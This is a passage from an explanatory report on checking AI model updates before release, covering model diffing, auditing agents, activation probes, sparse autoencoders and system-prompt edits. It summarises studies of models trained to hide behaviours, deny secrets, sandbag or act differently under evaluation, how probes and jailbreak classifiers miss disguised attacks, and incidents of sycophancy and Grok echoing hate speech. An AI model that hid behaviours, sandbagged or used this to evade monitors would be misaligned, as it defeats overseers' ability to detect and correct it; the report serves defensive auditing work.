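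For subtle changes, such as answers about 10 per cent longer or a different indentation in Python code, agents that could question both versions almost always beat agents that could question only the altered one. In one run, an agent with only the altered model reported that the model named every cat and dog Barnaby, which may well be true but wasn't what the researchers had changed.

### Differences that the answers leave out

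Both the pipelines and the agents missed that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user is a woman. They instead reported shorter answers and other damage from the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models, and the assumption appeared in fewer than 7 per cent of either model's answers, with no significant difference between them. The fine-tuned model does show the assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding.

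Random prompts are likely to miss rarer behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of including one that triggers it. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can make it rarer still. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to encourage violence and sabotage in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of conversations with such users, but on ordinary chats their predictions were almost identical to those of the original models.

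The researchers then tried to uncover the secret as an auditor would, using five methods. None worked unless the auditor knew the politician's identity, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. With the identity, direct questioning succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts. Without it, Petri, an automated auditing agent, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals. Having a language model read samples of the training data did work. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the mix, though it was less precise at that level. A company has the training data for its own updates, so it could run this check. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that examine a model's internals, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

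A model may also answer differently when it recognises a test. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was under evaluation, its answers to coding problems became more structured and formal. They also became more structured when the prompt mentioned deployment, so part of the effect may come from any such message. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder case, a contest in which a team of testers tried to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to answers alone was not enough to identify them. But the contest had one team of testers and reported no detection rates, and its researchers discount techniques that worked only after the team knew which models were underperforming.

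Finally, listing differences in behaviour doesn't explain them. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline reported harmful advice, short answers and invented facts in the Qwen model as separate claims. OpenAI's persona study, by contrast, linked misbehaviour on many subjects to particular latents, which a developer could monitor after the next update.

### Tests on planted behaviours

AuditBench is the largest comparison of the two kinds of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The agent could always chat with the model normally. The researchers added one other tool at a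 time and ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the reply's first words, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (internal) | 22.3% |

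The three best tools use only text. In each, a second model writes a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The tools need control over how the text reaches the model, which a developer has but a customer may not.

Internal tools helped on some models. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and lowered the rate by nearly four points on those with the stronger training against confession. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped most clearly in finding a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with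 the SAE, whose latents about government and AI policy suggested what to ask. With two of the text-only tools, the investigator found it in 15.

The investigator agent was part of the problem. For a model that faked its programming solutions, the SAE turned up latents about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have done better. The SAE was also built for the original Llama, so it may have had no latent for what the fine-tuning added. Most importantly for updates, the agent never saw the original model. AuditBench compares ways of examining a single model, so its results may not apply to diffing.

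Earlier tests had similar results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, including the Gemma model that assumes a female user. Supplying the first words of a reply revealed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of three settings. SAEs and the logit lens also beat reading the answers alone, but by less. Unlike a team checking an update, however, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the Gemma case had only to choose between two genders.

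The best result for internal methods comes from the Activation Difference Lens. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an agent using it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents limited to prompting. The lens works even on ordinary web text that never triggers the behaviour, which no comparison of answers can do. But such tests can make internal tools look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues found these tools unrealistically effective on one of their models until they mixed ordinary chats into its narrow training data.

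Damaged test models can bias the results the other way too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 small models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so tests on damaged models may understate how well it works on undamaged ones. It is therefore hard to say how any of these scores would apply to a commercial update.

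### What fits into a short release window

Comparing answers is the obvious first step. The computing costs about $100 and can finish in a day, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each claim can check 40 in ten hours. The comparison would probably have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025, whose flattery showed in everyday conversations. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably found planted flattery through ordinary chat. Agents are a good second step because they can look beyond the fixed prompts. Checking 50 of their findings would take a reviewer another day or two.

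Internal tools are worth the time when there is reason to distrust the answers, such as when the model shows signs of recognising tests, outsiders could have tampered with the training data, or the answers have changed in a way nobody can explain. Subtracting activations and using an existing dictionary to compare latent strengths both take little computing, so a team could do them on the same day it compares answers. It could then have a language model turn the latents that changed most into new prompts for both versions. The SAE served much the same purpose in the AI regulation case, although nobody seems to have tested the combination on a real update.

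Training a new crosscoder is harder to justify before a launch. Reading its latents could take weeks, and no published test shows a crosscoder finding a fault in a commercial update that comparing answers had missed. A company that wants one could train it on an early checkpoint or finish reading its latents after release.

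## How cheap are probes, and do they still work after an update?

Training a crosscoder for the hypothetical model takes about 2,700 GPU-hours, and interpreting its latents can take weeks. A probe takes minutes to train and has no latents to interpret, because someone has already chosen the property it should detect. Google runs probes on live traffic, so the compute they need is clearly manageable. It is less clear whether a probe built for one checkpoint still works on the next.

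### What a probe costs

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, train a probe for harmful prompts in a fairly typical way. They start with 4,000 prompts, half labelled harmful and half benign. They run the model on each prompt, average its activations at one layer over the tokens, and rescale the entries so that none dominates just because its numbers are large. The probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, and logistic regression finds the direction w and offset b that give harmful prompts high scores. A penalty on large entries in w keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training prompts, and they use a held-out fifth of the prompts to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. They then run other benign prompts through the model and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of them reach it.

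A probe scores a token with one multiplication and about one addition for each of the d entries in the token's activation. In the hypothetical model, d is 8,192, so the probe adds 16,384 operations per token. The model's forward pass, which produces the activations anyway, takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, roughly 12 million times as many. A thousand probes on one layer would add less than 0.01 per cent to the model's computation.

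Training a probe is also cheap. If the 4,000 prompts average 500 tokens, the model has to process 2 million tokens, which takes one GPU about 13 minutes and costs under a dollar. Fitting the probe then takes seconds.

Labels cost far more than computing. If a specialist paid $100 an hour needs two minutes per prompt, labelling 4,000 prompts takes 133 hours and costs about $13,000, about 20,000 times as much as the computing. Smaller sets can be enough for research. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used at most 1,000 examples per property. Post-training does not seem to increase the number needed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results for truth probes on OLMo-3, an open model, with up to a million labels. Probe error was lower on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of labels.

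Validation needs labelled prompts too. If a probe is meant to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, a threshold set on 1,000 of them depends on the ten or so that score highest. Chance can easily move that count by three either way, so the probe might actually flag 0.7 or 1.3 per cent. Shire and Kim used 5,000 benign prompts in the second phase of their study, which narrows the range but requires someone to confirm that more prompts are benign.

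### Probes in commercial systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so cybersecurity experts labelled both attack prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The training data included short prompts and conversations with several turns, but no very long prompts. The table compares three probes with Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

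| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

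The weighted error combines all the team's test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. A 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 0.01 per cent of that average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but this was not enough. The rolling version takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The team adapted the idea from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which used probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations.

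An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3 per cent of long attacks. But training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory.

The rolling probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, but its error is somewhat higher than Flash's. The two can be combined in a cascade, which the high-stakes study also used. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

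Disguised attacks remained a weakness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack prompts as stories, the rolling probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. Google DeepMind says these findings informed the misuse probes it has deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic turned to probes because its earlier safeguards were expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The screening models added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running Claude and increased refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 per cent.

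In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce the computing a detector needs by reusing calculations the model already does. A linear probe added almost no computing and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size. Retraining only the model's final layer produced a detector that did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

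*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe and a small classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks better than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. One reason is that a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two text classifiers often miss the same attacks. The probe's design mattered a great deal, and removing the smoothing of scores across tokens made it noticeably weaker. According to Anthropic's announcement, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole new system adds about 1 per cent to computation.

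The Haiku classifier takes text as input, so it can screen a new Claude model without retraining. The probe uses Sonnet 4's activations, so it needs little compute but would have to be retrained for another model.

### An old probe on new weights

The update in the toy example turned the flattery direction by about 47 degrees, and the old probe stopped firing. Real updates seem to be gentler. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

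The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured their performance with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

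A probe can still work after a rotation like this because it measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent on the DeepSeek versions, more than the angle predicts in every case, so part of the rotation was probably in directions the probes don't measure.

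Changing the prompts reduced the probes' performance more than updating the models' weights did. On a second benchmark, the same probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840 on their own base models. They also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, however, so it does not show whether a threshold still works after an update. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, harmful and benign alike, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 3.4 per cent of benign prompts. If the benign scores also spread out to a standard deviation of 1.2, it flags 6.4 per cent.

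Shire and Kim found this effect in real models. They kept each probe and its threshold fixed across 16 public updates and tested 18 cases. In the worst case, from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while AUC fell by only 0.0058, the largest AUC change in any case. In a cascade, that update would send about fifteen times as many benign prompts to the more compute-intensive classifier.

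In eight of the test cases, as in routine updates, the starting model was already an assistant. In six of these, the rate of false alarms stayed within a factor of two of its old level. It rose 2.3-fold from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, though the newer model also adds default system text to its input. From version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, it fell to about a twentieth of its old level, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 74 to 37 per cent. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms, because users complain only about the false alarms.

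*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also suggests that the first round of post-training changes a model the most. It followed OLMo-2-7B through four public checkpoints. The accuracy of a probe for information the model tracks within a text rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the first supervised step and then levelled off.

Duan got much less reassuring results when he tested probes for four properties on two small chat models, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to reduce the cost of running a model, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning a small set of add-on weights caused drops that large in 43 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent if the model was already quantized. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven fell below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan counts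 as unusable.

The frequency of large drops also depended on what the probe detects. Over all updates, they occurred in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information but only 8 per cent for probes that separate dangerous requests from safe ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar drops in AUC, of 0.08 to 0.10, after small fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B.

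Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their probes. Shire and Kim's 18 cases use the layer that worked best on the old model, while Duan counts six fixed layers equally. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes also lost up to 0.106, or 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large weights. Some of Duan's fine-tunes retrained the behaviour that a probe was meant to detect. So a well-chosen probe for harmful requests will often still work after a routine update, but a company can't assume that for every property.

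### Reusing the labels instead of the weights

The most expensive part of a probe is its set of labelled prompts, which is plain text and doesn't depend on any model. After an update, a company can run the stored prompts through the new checkpoint and fit a new probe, which costs less than a dollar under the earlier assumptions. This also works for a newly pretrained model whose activations have a different width, even though the old probe can't run on it.

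Refitting a probe after an update restores most of the performance it lost. In the 42 cases that Duan checked, a new probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Even where Tsatsos's old probes still worked well, new ones scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher. *Transferring Linear Features* reports a similar pattern between two sizes of Pythia. Probes carried from the smaller model to the larger worked reasonably well on most data sets but poorly on code and language identification, and retraining them on the larger model fixed this.

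Refitting a probe costs more when the prompts are very long. Running the hypothetical model on 1,000 prompts of 900,000 tokens takes about 100 GPU-hours, or $300, and the activations from one layer fill roughly 15 terabytes. A company that refits at every release would therefore benefit even more from a probe that learns from short prompts and still works on long ones.

Labels on the model's own replies are harder to reuse after an update than labels on prompts. A request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it, but a new version writes different replies, so someone has to label at least some of them. The company could feed the old replies to the new model, but the probe would then learn from text that the new model might never write. This matters for properties such as flattery and deception, which appear in replies. Frozen probes on replies also seem more fragile. In a small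 check by Duan, they lost 0.082 in AUC after updates, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

If the probe still ranks prompts well, resetting its threshold may be enough. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each new model and chose a new threshold. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, all of which started from a base model, this returned the false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold for the hypothetical model would take under four minutes on one GPU, but it can't restore detection that the update has weakened. At the same false alarm rate, the Mistral probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts after the update, down from 40 per cent.

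Duan prefers a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabelled text through both versions, learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but to count as successful, a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring the score above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that the map preserved the ranking but often left the threshold wrong. The false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another. The method would help a company that had lost its labels or wasn't allowed to keep them. A company that still has them can more simply refit the probe and reset the threshold at the same time.

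Probes can also go out of date because a company trains its model against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores as a training signal and warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. Its method therefore updates the probe after each change to the model, either continuing from the probe's current weights or fitting it from scratch. A company that trains against probes should probably keep a separate probe, with its own labels, for the release check.

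### Probes against dictionaries

A probe can read the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's activations. In theory, latents that match real concepts should carry over to unfamiliar prompts, whereas a probe trained on activations may learn accidental features of its training set. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by training both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then trying them on prompts unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes did worse, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

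Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar result across many data sets. Autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary methods on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

The result may arise because a dictionary leaves out part of each activation, while a plain probe can use all of it. A dictionary's latents may also match the model's features poorly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may be a harder or easier test than a commercial model, so that figure is weak evidence of the share recovered there.

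Four people on the 2025 report also worked on the Gemini probes, which use no dictionary. Google DeepMind's model diffing agents are also simpler tools, since they only read answers. The team kept working on dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. For a property that a company can already name, a plain probe is the better choice, and it avoids the 1,350 GPU-hours of training a dictionary for the hypothetical model.

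### What nobody thought to label

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that the main purpose of dictionaries was never to detect a named property. A probe can detect only properties that someone thought to label. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process in April 2025, and a company without a test for a problem is unlikely to have a labelled data set for it either.

The time needed for labelling limits how many probes can be trained in advance. Running a thousand probes would barely slow the model down, but training them would require 133,000 hours of labelling, at 133 hours per data set. Language models could do some of that work, and Google already generates its multi-turn training conversations synthetically, but people would still have to choose which properties to probe for and check the results.

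A probe also doesn't necessarily detect the property it is labelled with. On Tsatsos's second benchmark, the Llama probe beat a classifier that used just the prompt's text by only 0.03 in AUC, so the probe may mostly have been detecting alarming words. A probe can also stay steady while the model's behaviour changes. In another experiment in *Decodable In-Context State*, a version of OLMo-3 got worse at recalling information during reinforcement learning, from 59 to 51 per cent correct, while a probe for that information showed no trend.

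Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* partly answers the objection about labels. The company, which researches interpretability, used a probe-based method to find that OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The behaviour emerged during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The probe also identified the training examples responsible, and removing them before retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent. Once the probe existed, the method cost a tenth as much as the alternatives.

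Goodfire's result covers one behaviour, harmful compliance, in one small model, and most developers already look for that behaviour. For less expected changes, a company could use other tools to find the problem and a probe to monitor it afterwards. If a comparison of answers or latents revealed an unfamiliar behaviour, the company could use the passages that showed it as the first labelled examples for a probe, then refit the probe at every later release.

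## Does a new system prompt call for a new inspection?

When a company changes only the system prompt, the checkpoint stays the same, so there are no new weights to retrain its probes and dictionaries for. But these tools read activations, and the activation at each token depends on the text before it, so the same question produces different activations under a new prompt.

Suppose a new prompt includes an instruction to be warmer, and this adds (0.5, 0.5) to every activation in the toy example. The flattery probe's score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 at every token. A harmless token that used to score 1.0 now scores 1.7 and exceeds the threshold of 1.5. The score alone doesn't show whether the model has become more inclined to flatter or whether the prompt has pushed every activation along the probe's direction for an unrelated reason.

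### How far a prompt moves the activations

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how system prompts change the activations of 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 questions through each model without a system prompt, then again under each of 20 short ones, and compared the activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA equals 1 when the tokens' activations keep the same relations to one another. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95.

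Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50 per cent of layers on average, and prompts that set an output format changed 45 per cent. Safety prompts changed only 7 per cent, about the same as near-empty prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 82 per cent for personas and 9 per cent for safety.

A probe may still fail under a new safety prompt. CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing, so if a prompt adds the same vector to every token, CKA stays at exactly 1 while every probe score shifts, as in the toy example. Something like this may well be happening. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of the five kinds of prompt had caused a change in activations. It was right 97.8 per cent of the time on average, against 21 per cent for guessing, and did well even at layers where CKA barely changed.

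The size of the change is also a poor guide to whether an edit is dangerous. The instruction "You have no restrictions" changed each layer by almost the same amount as prompts telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of prompt use identical pathways in the model, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because CKA measures how much a layer changes, not in which direction. A company would need a probe or a labelled latent to tell the two apart. The persona and safety prompts were also only about 15 tokens long, far shorter than commercial prompts.

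### Text the tools were not trained on

If a prompt shifts all the scores equally, resetting the probe's threshold corrects for it. A prompt that brings in unfamiliar kinds of text is harder to correct for. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes two SAEs for a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. The web-trained SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance on conversations, and the chat-trained one explained 81 per cent.

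The gap was much wider for refusal. The researchers measured the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, then tried to rebuild it from each SAE's latents. It took more than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE to beat a single latent from the chat-trained one. They attribute this to harmful instructions being rare in web text, so an SAE with 32,768 latents does better to use them for something else.

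An SAE trained on the base model with conversations rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so for this task the training text mattered more than the checkpoint. These are interim results from one very small model, with one SAE for each combination. If they hold more widely, a prompt edit that gives an assistant a new kind of work could degrade an SAE more than a light round of post-training would. A change of tone probably wouldn't, but adding a browsing tool might, because it would add web pages and tool results to conversations that used to contain only chat.

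A longer system prompt can also dilute a probe that averages its score over every token, as long inputs did in tests by Kramár and colleagues. A 200-token request makes up 9 per cent of the input with a 2,000-token system prompt, but under 5 per cent with a 4,000-token one. Leaving the system prompt's tokens out of the average solves this.

### What a few lines did to Grok and Claude Code

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement by xAI that someone made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including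 one asking for a baseball player's statistics.

xAI reversed the change. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company says that whoever made it had got round the existing review process for prompts, and it promises extra checks. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit for a similar incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes.

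The July failure began in the software that assembles the prompt. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought old, discarded instructions back into use. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

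To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, it blames three lines. They told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. In some threads, Grok then put engagement ahead of its core values and echoed users' hate speech. Two of the three lines look harmless, and a reviewer reading only the text could easily have approved them.

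A prompt can also do damage that is much harder to see. On 16 April 2026, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. According to InfoQ (2026), broader tests later found a 3 per cent drop in quality on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which testing one edit at a time would not have revealed. Such a drop is also hard to detect by inspecting the model's internals, since nobody is likely to have a probe for "slightly worse at coding".

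### Predicting a trait from the prompt

A direction in activation space can give a warning before the model writes anything. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed a way to find such directions. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied much the same method to Llama 3.2 3B.

For each trait, they had another model write five pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. For empathy, one prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped those that hadn't followed the prompt. To get the trait's direction, they averaged the activations over the remaining compassionate answers and subtracted the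 average over the remaining detached ones. If the averages were (2, 2.5) and (1.4, 1.7), the direction would be (0.6, 0.8).

To score a new prompt, they take the activation at its last token, which can reflect everything before it, and measure the activation's component along that direction. The model processes the prompt once and doesn't need to generate any text.

Chen and colleagues tested how well such a reading predicts behaviour on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their system prompts ranged from discouraging to encouraging each of three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. The reading at the last token before the answer correlated with the strength of the trait in the answer at 0.75 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation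 was weaker among prompts of the same kind, so the method is better at catching an open instruction to flatter than a line that encourages flattery by accident, as Grok's lines encouraged hate speech.

Karny and colleagues tested how well their readings tracked the level of a trait that a prompt requested. They had a model write 25 prompts per trait, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5, and measured how much of the variation in the readings the requested level explained. It explained 73 to 90 per cent for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, about 56 per cent for sycophancy and 34 per cent for making things up. These figures are probably too high, because the team chose the layer that gave the best average on the same prompts, and they don't measure how the model then answered. The team also found that shorter prompts got stronger readings than longer ones with the same meaning,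 so a company that compares an old prompt with a longer new one could mistake the effect of the extra length for a milder personality.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction in a model's activations that measures how far it has moved from its usual character. They took the model's average activation while it answered as itself and subtracted its average while it played hundreds of roles. They then gave larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters, a role in the system prompt and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The model's position on this axis during its first answer had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the usual character, but the demon was more harmful. Models near their usual character very rarely gave harmful answers, so a normal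 reading is more informative than an unusual one.

Their results also show that scoring the system prompt alone isn't enough, because a prompt that looks fine by itself may still cause problems with some users. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved the model away from its usual character, but coding tasks didn't.

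The directions may last for some time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they remain useful across checkpoints and stages of post-training, though it covers only four traits. Finding them can be harder. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard recipe yields no direction, although a direction borrowed from a related fine-tuned model sometimes works. Karny and colleagues suspect that refusals leave fewer usable examples of unsafe traits, the traits for which a safety team most needs directions. Steering with a direction is not a guaranteed test of it either, because in *Persona Non Grata* (2026), steering a model towards a persona and prompting it to adopt that persona produced quite different activations (cosine similarity 0.11 to 0.20).

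### Replaying old conversations under the new prompt

These findings suggest a check that takes little compute. A company stores a fixed set of conversations, each cut off just before an assistant reply, and runs them through the same checkpoint with the old system prompt and then with the new one. It records the probe scores and latents at the last token, then compares the two runs for each conversation.

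For the hypothetical model, suppose we run 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens under both the old and new system prompts, each 3,000 tokens long. The two runs process 16 million tokens, which takes one GPU about 1.8 hours and costs about $5. Reading a dictionary with a million latents at every token would add about 9 per cent. If a probe fires on 20 conversations under the old prompt and 200 under the new one, the prompt has clearly changed something, but a rise from 20 to 25 could be noise.

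A rise of about the same size in every conversation is harder to interpret. It may be harmless, but a prompt that makes the assistant more flattering to everyone would produce the same pattern. Resetting the threshold would then hide the flattery, so someone has to read some of the new answers first.

The obvious alternative is to read the model's answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a candidate model writes the next reply in real, de-identified conversations and an auditor checks the results. The developer can then forecast how often a fault will occur and compare the forecast with how often users encounter it after release. The method was designed for new models, but it works as well when only the prompt is new. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank Nubank uses a simpler version for its customer service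 agents. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and revealed changes in behaviour, failed tool calls and a faulty serving configuration.

At the prices assumed earlier, writing 500-token answers under both prompts and having a model judge them would cost about $55. That is ten times as much as the activation replay, but still too little to determine which check to use. Answers can also reveal faults that nobody has a probe for. The activation replay's one real advantage is that it gives the same reading each time. Answers vary between attempts, so detecting a tendency that appears in one answer in twenty may take many attempts per conversation.

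Either replay would probably have caught Grok's May failure, since the fault appeared even in replies about baseball. The July failure depended on the thread Grok was answering, so the stored conversations would have needed to include some hateful ones. In both cases the check would also have needed to run automatically on the full prompt as Grok received it, because in May someone bypassed the review and in July the change was to code.

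It is unclear whether anyone has published an activation replay on a production prompt. The persona studies used open models and prompts written for the experiments. Because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, outsiders could run successive versions through an open model and check whether the readings identify the edits that caused trouble. That would test the method, but the readings would show how the open model reacts to the prompts, not how Grok does.

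## What internal inspection have developers fitted in before a release?

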